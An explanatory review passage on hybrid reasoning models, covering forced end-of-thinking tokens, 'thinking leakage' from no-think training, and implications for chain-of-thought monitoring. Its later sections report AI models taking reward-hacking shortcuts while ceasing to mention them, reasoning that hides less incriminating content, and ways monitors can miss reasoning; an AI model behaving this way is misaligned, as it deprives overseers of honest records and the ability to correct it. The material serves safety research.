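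Their example comes from AutoThink, one of these methods. The model had to work out how long a nine-kilometre walk takes, including a coffee stop. It wrote the end-of-thinking token immediately, deliberated at length with "Wait" and "Alternatively", then wrote a second end-of-thinking token and gave the correct answer, 204 minutes. Under AutoThink's rules, this counts as a response without thinking. After the first stage of AutoThink training, such responses averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,976 for responses with an open thinking block.

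AdaptThink, another of these methods, caps the length of responses that skip the thinking, to limit deliberation in them. It uses the same cap for every question, and Gan and colleagues argue that no single cap can work. Long deliberation about an easy question may take fewer tokens than a plain solution to a hard one, so a cap high enough to allow the solution would also allow the deliberation.

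They therefore set a separate cap for each question. During training the model answers each question several times, sometimes with thinking. The text after a completed thinking block should be a clean solution, so its length shows how many tokens a solution to that question needs. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the lengths of these solutions, the cap is

$$L = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j.$$

If the solutions average 400 tokens, a response that skips the thinking may have up to 800. When none of the sampled responses used thinking, the cap is 1,000. The rewards are:

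| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Thinking skipped, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Thinking skipped, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

Hidden deliberation that exceeds the length cap now receives a lower reward than a wrong answer. Gan and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B this way and compared the result with published models that other groups had trained from the same base model. Accuracy and total length are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

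| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, all responses | Tokens when thinking skipped | Share skipped on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 12,736 | | 0% |
| AutoThink, first stage | 34.5% | 8,140 | 5,876 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, default setting | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 | 44.2% |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 | 0% |
| Per-question caps | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 | 1.7% |

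Per-question caps kept responses short when thinking was skipped, and on every benchmark fewer than 10% of these responses contained words like "Wait". The share was even lower for Thinkless. It sets the format before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on about two million examples, 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning uses.

The comparison makes the per-question caps look somewhat better than they are. The model trained with them skipped thinking on only 1.7% of AIME responses, against 44.2% for AdaptThink, so its skipped responses come mostly from easier questions, where answers are shorter anyway. The training seems to have worked partly by moving hard questions back into the thinking block. That is sensible if the model is free to choose, but it doesn't show what the model would do on a hard question if the software closed the block first.

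ASRR, the training method from *When to Continue Thinking*, deliberately lets the model resume reasoning on hard questions, so the end-of-thinking token is not meant to stop reasoning every time.

### Where do the gains from no-think training come from?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a hybrid model's quick answers. The thinking block stays closed throughout, and the model gets no bonus for skipping reasoning. This often raises accuracy considerably. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined whether the model learns better ways to answer or goes back to the reasoning it already does in thinking mode. Both call the second possibility "thinking leakage". This term describes where a training gain comes from, whereas "reasoning leakage" describes what appears in the answer.

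Zhu and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested QwQ-32B, trained three Qwen3 models in no-think mode on competition mathematics. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, before → after training | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
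| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Shift towards the thinking state | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

Accuracy rose in all three, and in Qwen3-8B it went from 0.17 to 0.43. The original 8B model scores 0.74 with thinking on.

For the think win rate, the researchers used the original model to compute how much more probable each response would be inside an open thinking block than after a closed one. They then compared the scores of trained and untrained responses in pairs. After training, the 8B model's response scored higher than the untrained model's in 94% of pairs.

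The last row concerns the internal state. The researchers had the original model read the same text in both modes and took the average difference between its internal states, $v$. They then measured how far training had moved the no-think state, $\delta$, and calculated how much of that movement lay along $v$:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\langle \delta, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that training moved the model as far in this direction as switching thinking on does. Qwen3-8B moved a little over half that far. It also moved about as much in other directions, and it still writes far fewer reflection words per response (13) than the original does with thinking on (120 or more).

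None of this shows that returning to its thinking mode made the model more accurate, because a model that had learned something new might also write longer answers. To test for a causal link, Zhu and colleagues intervened on the model's weights, internal states and attention heads.

### Exaggerating the training

Training changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. The researchers scaled this change by a factor $c$, without further training, and ran Qwen3-8B in no-think mode with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$.

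| $c$ | Accuracy | Tokens | Responses with an end-of-thinking token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 24,700 | 54% |

The original model wrote no end-of-thinking tokens in 1,260 no-think responses, and the reward did not depend on the token. The template had already closed the only thinking block, so these models were closing a block they had never opened. Across all the scaled models, 443 responses contained the token, each exactly once, at a median of 91% of the way through, close to the median of 92% in normal thinking mode.

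This resembles how R1-Distill-14B writes the end-of-thinking token again after an early exit, except that no one had cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Qwen3-8B started closing the block again when its long reasoning returned, which supports the idea that the token is part of a learned sequence and doesn't depend on whether a block is formally open.

Accuracy never exceeded the original thinking mode's 0.74, as expected if the update mainly points back towards that mode. The evidence is exploratory because the researchers tried the scaling factors on the same 90 problems, and many responses ran out of tokens at the higher values.

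### Replacing eight dimensions

The internal state of Qwen3-8B at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Zhu and colleagues looked for a small part of this state that separates the two modes. They compared the original model's states in the two modes on identical text, then took the average difference and the seven further directions in which the difference varied most. These eight directions span a subspace, described by a matrix $Q$.

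The trained model then generated responses while the original model read the same tokens alongside it. In all but the last layer, the software replaced the trained model's component in the subspace with the original's and left everything else alone:

$$h_{\text{trained}} \leftarrow h_{\text{trained}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{trained}}).$$

| Component replaced in the trained model | Accuracy | Share of the gain removed |
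|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | |
| Eight dimensions that separate the modes | 0.244 | 75% |
| Eight dimensions with the most general variation | 0.361 | 22% |
| Eight random dimensions | 0.417 | −3% |
| The average difference alone | 0.361 | 22% |

The untrained model scored 0.189 in this experiment. Replacing the eight dimensions also shortened the responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. In the reverse experiment, giving the untrained model the trained model's component raised its accuracy to 0.300, half of the gain from training, without changing its weights.

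This is good causal evidence that much of the improvement depends on the part of the state that distinguishes thinking from not thinking. The controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. However, each accuracy comes from only 180 responses, so 75% is a rough figure.

### The heads that read the empty block

In no-think mode, Qwen3's prompt ends with an empty thinking block of four tokens: the opening and closing markers, each followed by a blank line. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that goes to this block. The share was below 1% for about 90% of heads and 10% or more for only five to seven heads in each model.

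They then blocked attention to the empty block in selected heads of the original models and measured the shift towards the thinking state.

| Attention blocked in | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| The 5% that attend most to the block | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| A random 5% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In Qwen3-8B, 5% of the heads is 58 out of 1,152. When those heads could not attend to the empty block, the model's internal state was most of the way to thinking mode, even though the block was still in the prompt. The off state of these models therefore depends on a few dozen heads attending to four tokens.

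Reinforcement learning acts through some of the same heads. Copying the output of a single head from the trained 8B model into the original model reproduced 44% of the shift. That head ranks in the top 0.2% for attention to the empty block. The effects of different heads don't simply add up, so the 44% isn't a share of a fixed total.

The models in these experiments read recorded responses without generating any text, so the results concern internal states and predictions. They don't show that a model with blocked heads would start to reason at length. The measurements of its predictions also leave out the first token of the answer, where the two modes differed by 17 to 20 nats (a unit of difference between predictions), compared with only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token afterwards. The large difference at the first token fits the finding in *Mid-Think* that a single "Okay" after a closed block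 brings back much of the long reasoning.

### A small preference, repeated

The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $s$ the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. With five responses and rewards of 1 or −1, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 1.79, while each correct response in a group with four gets only 0.45. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for about four times as much as a routine one, and hard questions are where long reasoning helps most.

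Zhu and colleagues checked whether the advantages favour thinking-style text. They sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the untrained 8B model. Correct answers looked more like thinking than wrong answers to the same question, but the win rate differed by only 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on how many of the five were correct.

A single training step computed from these advantages moved the model 0.0075 towards the thinking state. When the advantages were shuffled within each group, the step moved it 0.0022 the other way, so the effect depends on which responses get the reward. Sixty-seven steps of the original size would add up to a shift of 0.50, close to the measured 0.56. Training steps may not add up so simply, but the match suggests that a slight preference, repeated at each step, is enough to produce the measured shift.

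### Steering and counter-steering

*Thinking Leakage*, the September 2026 study by Liu and Honavar, covers more training methods. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in no-think mode with GRPO, with fine-tuning on written reasoning, and with self-distillation, in which the original model is the teacher. They tested on 120 competition problems, with 16 responses to each.

Their main tool is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state while it writes. The vector $v$ is the average state of the original model when it responds with thinking on, minus its average state with thinking off. At layer 20, for every token the model writes,

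$$h \leftarrow h + d\,v,$$

where $d$ is the dose. Steering the untrained model tests whether a push towards the thinking state is enough to raise accuracy. For Qwen3-8B in no-think mode it was:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| Steered, $d = 1$ | 33.5% | 6,850 |
| Steered, $d = 1.5$ | 43.5% | 10,773 |
| Steered, $d = 2$ | 45.1% | 14,587 |
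| Trained with GRPO, thinking off | 47.2% | 9,293 |
| Original, thinking on | 55.7% | 17,782 |

Steering recovered 92% to 110% of the best training gain across the three models, without changing any weights.

Counter-steering tests whether a trained model depends on the same push. The researchers measured how far training had moved the no-think state along $v$, as a fraction $D$ of the full gap between the modes, and took exactly that much away:

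$$h \leftarrow h - D\,v.$$

The share of the gain that disappears is the leakage ratio,

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{trained}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{counter-steered}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{trained}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}.$$

The table shows five of the nine checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) that had become more accurate and moved towards the thinking state. "Loops" is the share of responses stuck in repetition, before and after counter-steering.

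| Checkpoint | Original | Trained | Counter-steered | $\lambda$ | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% | 2.2% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% | 1.6% → 6.8% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% | 1.6% → 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% | 2.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% | 4.8% → 28.2% |

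Across all nine, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. Removing the trained model's movement along a random direction made almost no difference. In two checkpoints, training had moved the model away from the thinking state and made it worse. For those two, the same procedure added $v$ instead of subtracting it, and accuracy rose slightly. An intervention that only damaged the model would have lowered accuracy there too.

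The loops are a reason for caution about the highest ratio. Counter-steering caused the most repetition in the checkpoint with that ratio, and a response that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Liu and Honavar found that 91% of the lost accuracy remained when they counted only responses that ended normally, but that figure is an average, and the self-distilled model may have lost more to repetition than the others.

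Fine-tuned models depended on leakage more than models trained with GRPO. At equal accuracy, fine-tuning had moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards the thinking state as GRPO had. This isn't surprising, since fine-tuning in no-think mode on long reasoning from another source trains a model to reason in its answer.

### How far do the two studies agree?

For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, Zhu and colleagues removed 75% of the gain by replacing eight dimensions in nearly every layer, and Liu and Honavar removed 42% to 49% by subtracting a single direction in one layer, so the figures aren't estimates of the same quantity. When Zhu and colleagues used a single direction, they removed only 22%, but they had defined it by comparing the two modes on identical text, while Liu and Honavar compared the model's own responses in each mode. The measured share depends on how much of the state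 the researcher counts as "thinking".

Liu and Honavar don't treat the rest of the gain as new ability, because some of it could be leakage that one direction misses.

The trained models seem to have learned to reason more economically than the steered ones, even if much of the reasoning was already there before training. The GRPO model reached 47.2% with 9,293 tokens, while the steered model used 14,587 tokens to reach 45.1%. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues steered the original 8B model until it wrote about as many reflection words as the trained one, it scored only 0.29, while the trained model scored 0.43.

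In Qwen3-8B, GRPO moved the no-think state by 66% of the original gap between the modes, mostly towards the thinking state, which itself moved by only 10%. For anyone who wants a working off switch, the direction of this movement matters more than the exact percentage. A developer who reports higher no-think accuracy should also report the length of the answers, because otherwise a model whose off setting has stopped working looks like a better model.

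### Teaching a model to close the block on time

If a model reliably closed its own thinking block at a set length, nobody would need to insert the token. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to train a 14B hybrid model from Nous Research to do this. With thinking on, the model used up its whole 40,960-token context on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems.

They began with a limit of 20,000 tokens. They collected 10,709 responses in which the model was still thinking at that limit, inserted the end-of-thinking token and let the model write an answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on these responses, mixed with some of its earlier training data. A control model got the same number of ordinary examples instead. The table shows the share of responses that still hadn't closed the thinking block after 32,768 tokens.

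| Benchmark | Before | Trained on whole responses | Control | Trained on the closing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2% | 34.0% | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9% | 34.9% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18.2% | 49.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.0% | 39.7% | 24.2% | 0.5% |

Training on whole responses made the problem worse on three of the four benchmarks. The control run also raised the GPQA figure, so the forced closings account for only part of the rise to 49.6%. But the forcibly closed responses led to more overlong thinking than the control did on all four benchmarks.

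The likely reason is that each example contained 20,000 tokens of rambling and only one token that ended it, so the model was mostly trained on rambling. Teknium and colleagues suspect that the model learned phrases that prolong reasoning, such as "Alternatively", but say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

Next they kept the same examples but computed the training loss only on the end-of-thinking token and the token that ends the response. The long reasoning stayed in the model's input, but the model was no longer trained to imitate it. This reduced the share of overlong responses to 0.6% or less, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 35.4% on AIME 2024 and from 48.8% to 27.3% on AIME 2025.

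Raising the limit to 30,000 tokens recovered most of the loss. The final version scored 55.4% and 46.8% on the two exams, and at most 0.2% of responses on any benchmark failed to close the block within the full context. LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.5%, but the control run had reached 46.0% without any forced closings, so stopping on time may not have contributed to the rise.

Teknium and colleagues also noticed that the model would write an answer after its thinking block was forced closed, even before this training. Their overlong rate, like the control score for budget forcing, only measures whether the block closes, so it would not count any reasoning that continued in the answer.

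## What do the failures mean for controlling and reading a model's reasoning?

Inserting an end-of-thinking token gives full control over where the thinking block ends, but controlling the model's behaviour is harder. Koh and colleagues conclude that imposing the format from outside doesn't guarantee that the model moves from reasoning to answering.

Safety researchers also study a model's own control over what it writes while thinking. For example, they ask whether a model can solve a genetics problem without using a certain word in its reasoning. The insertion experiments show that a person can control the format without controlling the behaviour. They provide little evidence about the model's own control, because the software edits the text and the model continues it without being asked to word its reasoning differently.

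### What a "no thinking" score measures

Researchers often estimate how much thinking contributes by closing the block and subtracting one accuracy from another, $A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{closed}}$. What they usually want to know is $A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{none}}$, where $A_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy of the same model with no written reasoning anywhere. The estimate is therefore wrong by

$$A_{\text{closed}} - A_{\text{none}},$$

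which is whatever the model gains by reasoning in its answer.

This error can be large. QwQ-32B lost only 3.4 points when Koh and colleagues closed its thinking block, but it mostly reasoned in its answers instead, so the small loss doesn't show what it can do without reasoning.

Forcing a bare answer can cause the opposite error. An unreadable answer box, like many of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, scores zero even if the model could have answered. Evaluators can at least label the condition accurately, as "thinking block closed" instead of "no reasoning", and report answer length with the score.

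### Experiments that force an early answer

Some researchers cut a model's reasoning at several points and force an answer at each one to test whether the later reasoning mattered. If the model gives the same answer after a fifth of its reasoning as it does after all of it, the rest looks unnecessary. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model resumes reasoning after the cut, because the answer then draws on more reasoning than the researcher counted.

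*Drop the Act* (2026) gives an exact definition that shows the problem. Let $F(x, y_{1:t})$ be the model's answer to question $x$ when the software keeps the first $t$ steps of reasoning and appends an instruction to stop and answer. If $a^\star$ is the correct answer, the commitment point is

$$c = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^\star\}.$$

The study labels every step after $c$ as written after the answer was recoverable. Suppose a model needs eight of its ten steps. If it resumes reasoning after a cut at step 3 and works out the rest, $c$ is 3, and steps 4 to 8 get the wrong label. A lucky guess at an early cut has the same effect.

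Boppana, Ma and colleagues prevented the model from resuming its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), they forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. With DeepSeek-R1, their software cut off the reasoning, inserted the end-of-thinking token and started a structured answer in which the next token should be a letter from A to D. The model could write only that token, and the researchers read the probabilities of the four letters.

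They also used an attention probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal states during uninterrupted reasoning. For comparison, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read only the text so far and judged which option, if any, the reasoning had settled on.

The researchers then compared how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. In the table, a value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the other method. A high value means the answer was available early, but the text took longer to reveal it.

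| Model | Questions | Probe compared with text reader | Forced answer compared with text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the general-knowledge questions, both models often had the answer long before they wrote it. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On the harder science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text indicated an answer about as early as its forced answers did, so the written reasoning seems to have helped it reach the answer. The pattern is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. The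 agreement between the two methods matters because resumed reasoning can't have affected the probe.

The one-token limit doesn't make a model ready to answer, though. In the smaller distilled models, forced answers were less accurate than the probe, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that ending the thinking abruptly puts these models in an unfamiliar situation. For R1-Distill-14B and R1-Distill-32B, forced answers even became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, although the models had more reasoning to draw on by then. The 14B model is the one that often resumed reasoning after an early exit. If it was about to write "Wait", a forced letter may poorly predict the answer it would have reached.

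*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) allows up to 50 tokens for the early answer, a looser limit that leaves more room for error. It scores a response 1 if the early answer differs from the answer after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B's immediate answers averaged about 30 tokens, so 50 could hold a line or two of arithmetic. Any such working would make the two answers agree more often and lower the score. The paper warns that asking for only an answer may change how the model processes the question.

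Neither limit suits every task. *Drop the Act* also forces answers to programming problems and runs the code against tests. A program needs more than one token, and a limit long enough for a program also leaves room for some reasoning.

### Where a reader has to look

Resumed reasoning is usually easy to see, but it appears in the answering phase. This matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

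A monitor that reads only the thinking block would miss any reasoning the model does afterward, which can be long. When QwQ-32B wrote a second end-of-thinking token after a DynaSoR exit, its median answering phase was 11 to 16 times as long as in its other responses, depending on the benchmark. The monitor should therefore read the whole output, including anything the model sends to tools.

Where resumed reasoning appears also depends on how the software splits the output. If it splits at the first end-of-thinking token, the resumed reasoning ends up in the reply, where the user sees it. If it splits at the last one, the resumed reasoning goes into the thinking field only if the model produces a second token; otherwise it stays in the reply. Either way, a program can't assume that the field labelled "thinking" contains all of the reasoning.

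Reasoning that resumes in the answer may also be less trustworthy than ordinary thinking, though this is an open question. OpenAI says it is committed to not training directly on its frontier models' chains of thought, because such pressure could make the text less informative. Training does reward or penalise answers, so reasoning loses that protection when a model moves it into the answer.

### A short answer can still involve computation

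If a model writes no reasoning after a closed thinking block, a monitor has no reasoning to read, but the model may still have done some of the work internally. QwQ-32B's near-miss answers suggested this for arithmetic, and a June 2026 study found stronger evidence of it in decisions about harmful requests.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. They used four safety classifiers to determine whether each final response was a refusal. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its thinking.

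They report an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. To understand this measure, take one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives the refusal the higher score $s$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refusal}} > s_{\text{compliance}}),$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of predictions are right, because the measure only concerns ranking. For actual predictions, the researchers averaged the accuracy on refusals and on compliances, which came to between 76% and 88%.

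A classifier given only the first word scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on harmful and harmless requests together, while the one given the internal state scored 0.90 to 0.97, so the first word can't explain the result. The signal became strong near the end of the prompt, so the model had apparently computed most of it while it processed the request.

Being able to predict a decision doesn't prove that the model has already made it. Some requests are so clear that almost any process would end in the same place, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested whether the later thinking changed the outcome. They cut each chain of reasoning after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from each point. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, the variation is

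$$4q(1-q).$$

This is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split would give. If a model resumed reasoning after the cut, its responses would have had more chances to diverge, so resumed reasoning probably doesn't explain their agreement.

Resumption could have distorted another of their results. In 15% to 34% of the reasoning chains, the text swung at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. The researchers sampled 100 responses from just before and just after each swing and found no significant effect in 71% to 92% of cases. But a model that resumed reasoning after being cut off just before a swing might have made the same swing anyway, which would make the two sets of responses look alike. Koh and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of one of the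 four models, rarely resumed reasoning, but they didn't test the other three families.

Turning thinking on changed the majority decision for 3% to 30% of requests, based on 32 responses in each setting. It didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. These percentages may be too low, because any deliberation in the thinking-off answers would make the two settings look more similar than they are.

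When one of these models weighs arguments about a request at length, a reader shouldn't assume that the outcome depended on it. But Ri and colleagues go slightly beyond the evidence when they describe the thinking as mostly rationalisation after the fact. The first 20% of the thinking could still matter, and 8% to 29% of the swings did affect the outcome, nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

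Newer designs may move even more of the reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". Such a model can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, and an end-of-thinking token does not limit that computation.

### How well do models control their own reasoning?

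*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that test how well a model can control its own chain of thought. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a relevant word or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning chains that follow the instruction.

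Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". OpenAI's March 2026 article on the same research, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, reports overall scores from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. Misreading the task doesn't fully explain the failures, since the models' reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, followed by further violations. The models followed such instructions better in their final answers than in their reasoning.

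Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with harder problems, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. In one Olmo model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score more than tenfold. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score slightly.

Length alone could explain part of this. A chain of thought with one forbidden word in it counts as a failure. If a model avoids the word in each sentence with probability 0.99, it gets through $n$ sentences with probability

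$$0.99^n,$$

which is 61% for 50 sentences and less than 1% for 500. A model could therefore score lower on longer reasoning without having any less control over each sentence. For a monitor this hardly matters, because one revealing sentence may be enough.

The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to models with harmful aims. Chen and colleagues want to know whether such a model could keep those aims out of its reasoning, but they test whether models follow harmless instructions from a user. OpenAI calls the tasks a practical proxy and warns that they may give too high or too low an estimate. It also says that nobody yet understands why the scores are so low.

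### Defect or reassurance?

In the March article, OpenAI calls low controllability "a feature, not a bug", since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide things in it. Koh and colleagues also describe reasoning that is hard to control, but they treat unreliable stopping as a defect because it uses up the tokens that an early exit is meant to save.

The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. Operators want to control how much a model reasons, while safety researchers worry that the model could control what its reasoning reveals. A model could stop promptly whenever someone closes its thinking block and still be unable to avoid the word "chromosome" while the block is open. We therefore can't infer Qwen3-14B's score on CoT-Control from its low regeneration rate, or infer from QwQ-32B's high rate that its reasoning is honest.

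Controlling a model's reasoning and reading it could conflict, depending on how developers fix the defect. If a developer trains a model to adjust its reasoning on request, the model might also become better at shaping the content of that reasoning. This would be easy to check by running CoT-Control before and after such training.

There is a more basic conflict between saving tokens and monitoring a model's reasoning. An operator who wants to save tokens would ideally have a model that answers every question correctly right after a closed thinking block, but a monitor would then have no reasoning to read. When QwQ-32B keeps reasoning in its answer after the end-of-thinking token, it uses extra tokens but leaves a record of its work.

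Recent evidence makes this conflict more pressing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control it. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training did better without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability, which complicates the earlier finding that reinforcement learning lowers it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

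Individual models already show signs of this. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Cheng (2026) points out in an October forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. The low scores from March therefore describe the models tested then and are a poor basis for assumptions about reasoning models in general.

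### A penalty on written reasoning

Judging a model's behaviour by its text can be misleading, as a training accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

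Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

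The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared, and it overstates the change in how many shortcuts the model mentioned at all. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. These figures are rough because features associated with hacking aren't a direct count of shortcuts.

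Similarly, R1-Distill-14B's answers grew longer when Koh and colleagues banned it from writing a second end-of-thinking token. In both cases, suppressing a visible sign of a behaviour removed the sign but not the behaviour. The ban only blocked a token during generation, whereas the penalty changed the model through training. Google's case is more serious because an unmentioned shortcut is harder to notice than a long answer.

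The Google result comes from one small training run that wasn't part of any production model, so the effect may not be the same size in other models. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Its researchers could detect the silent shortcuts only because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.
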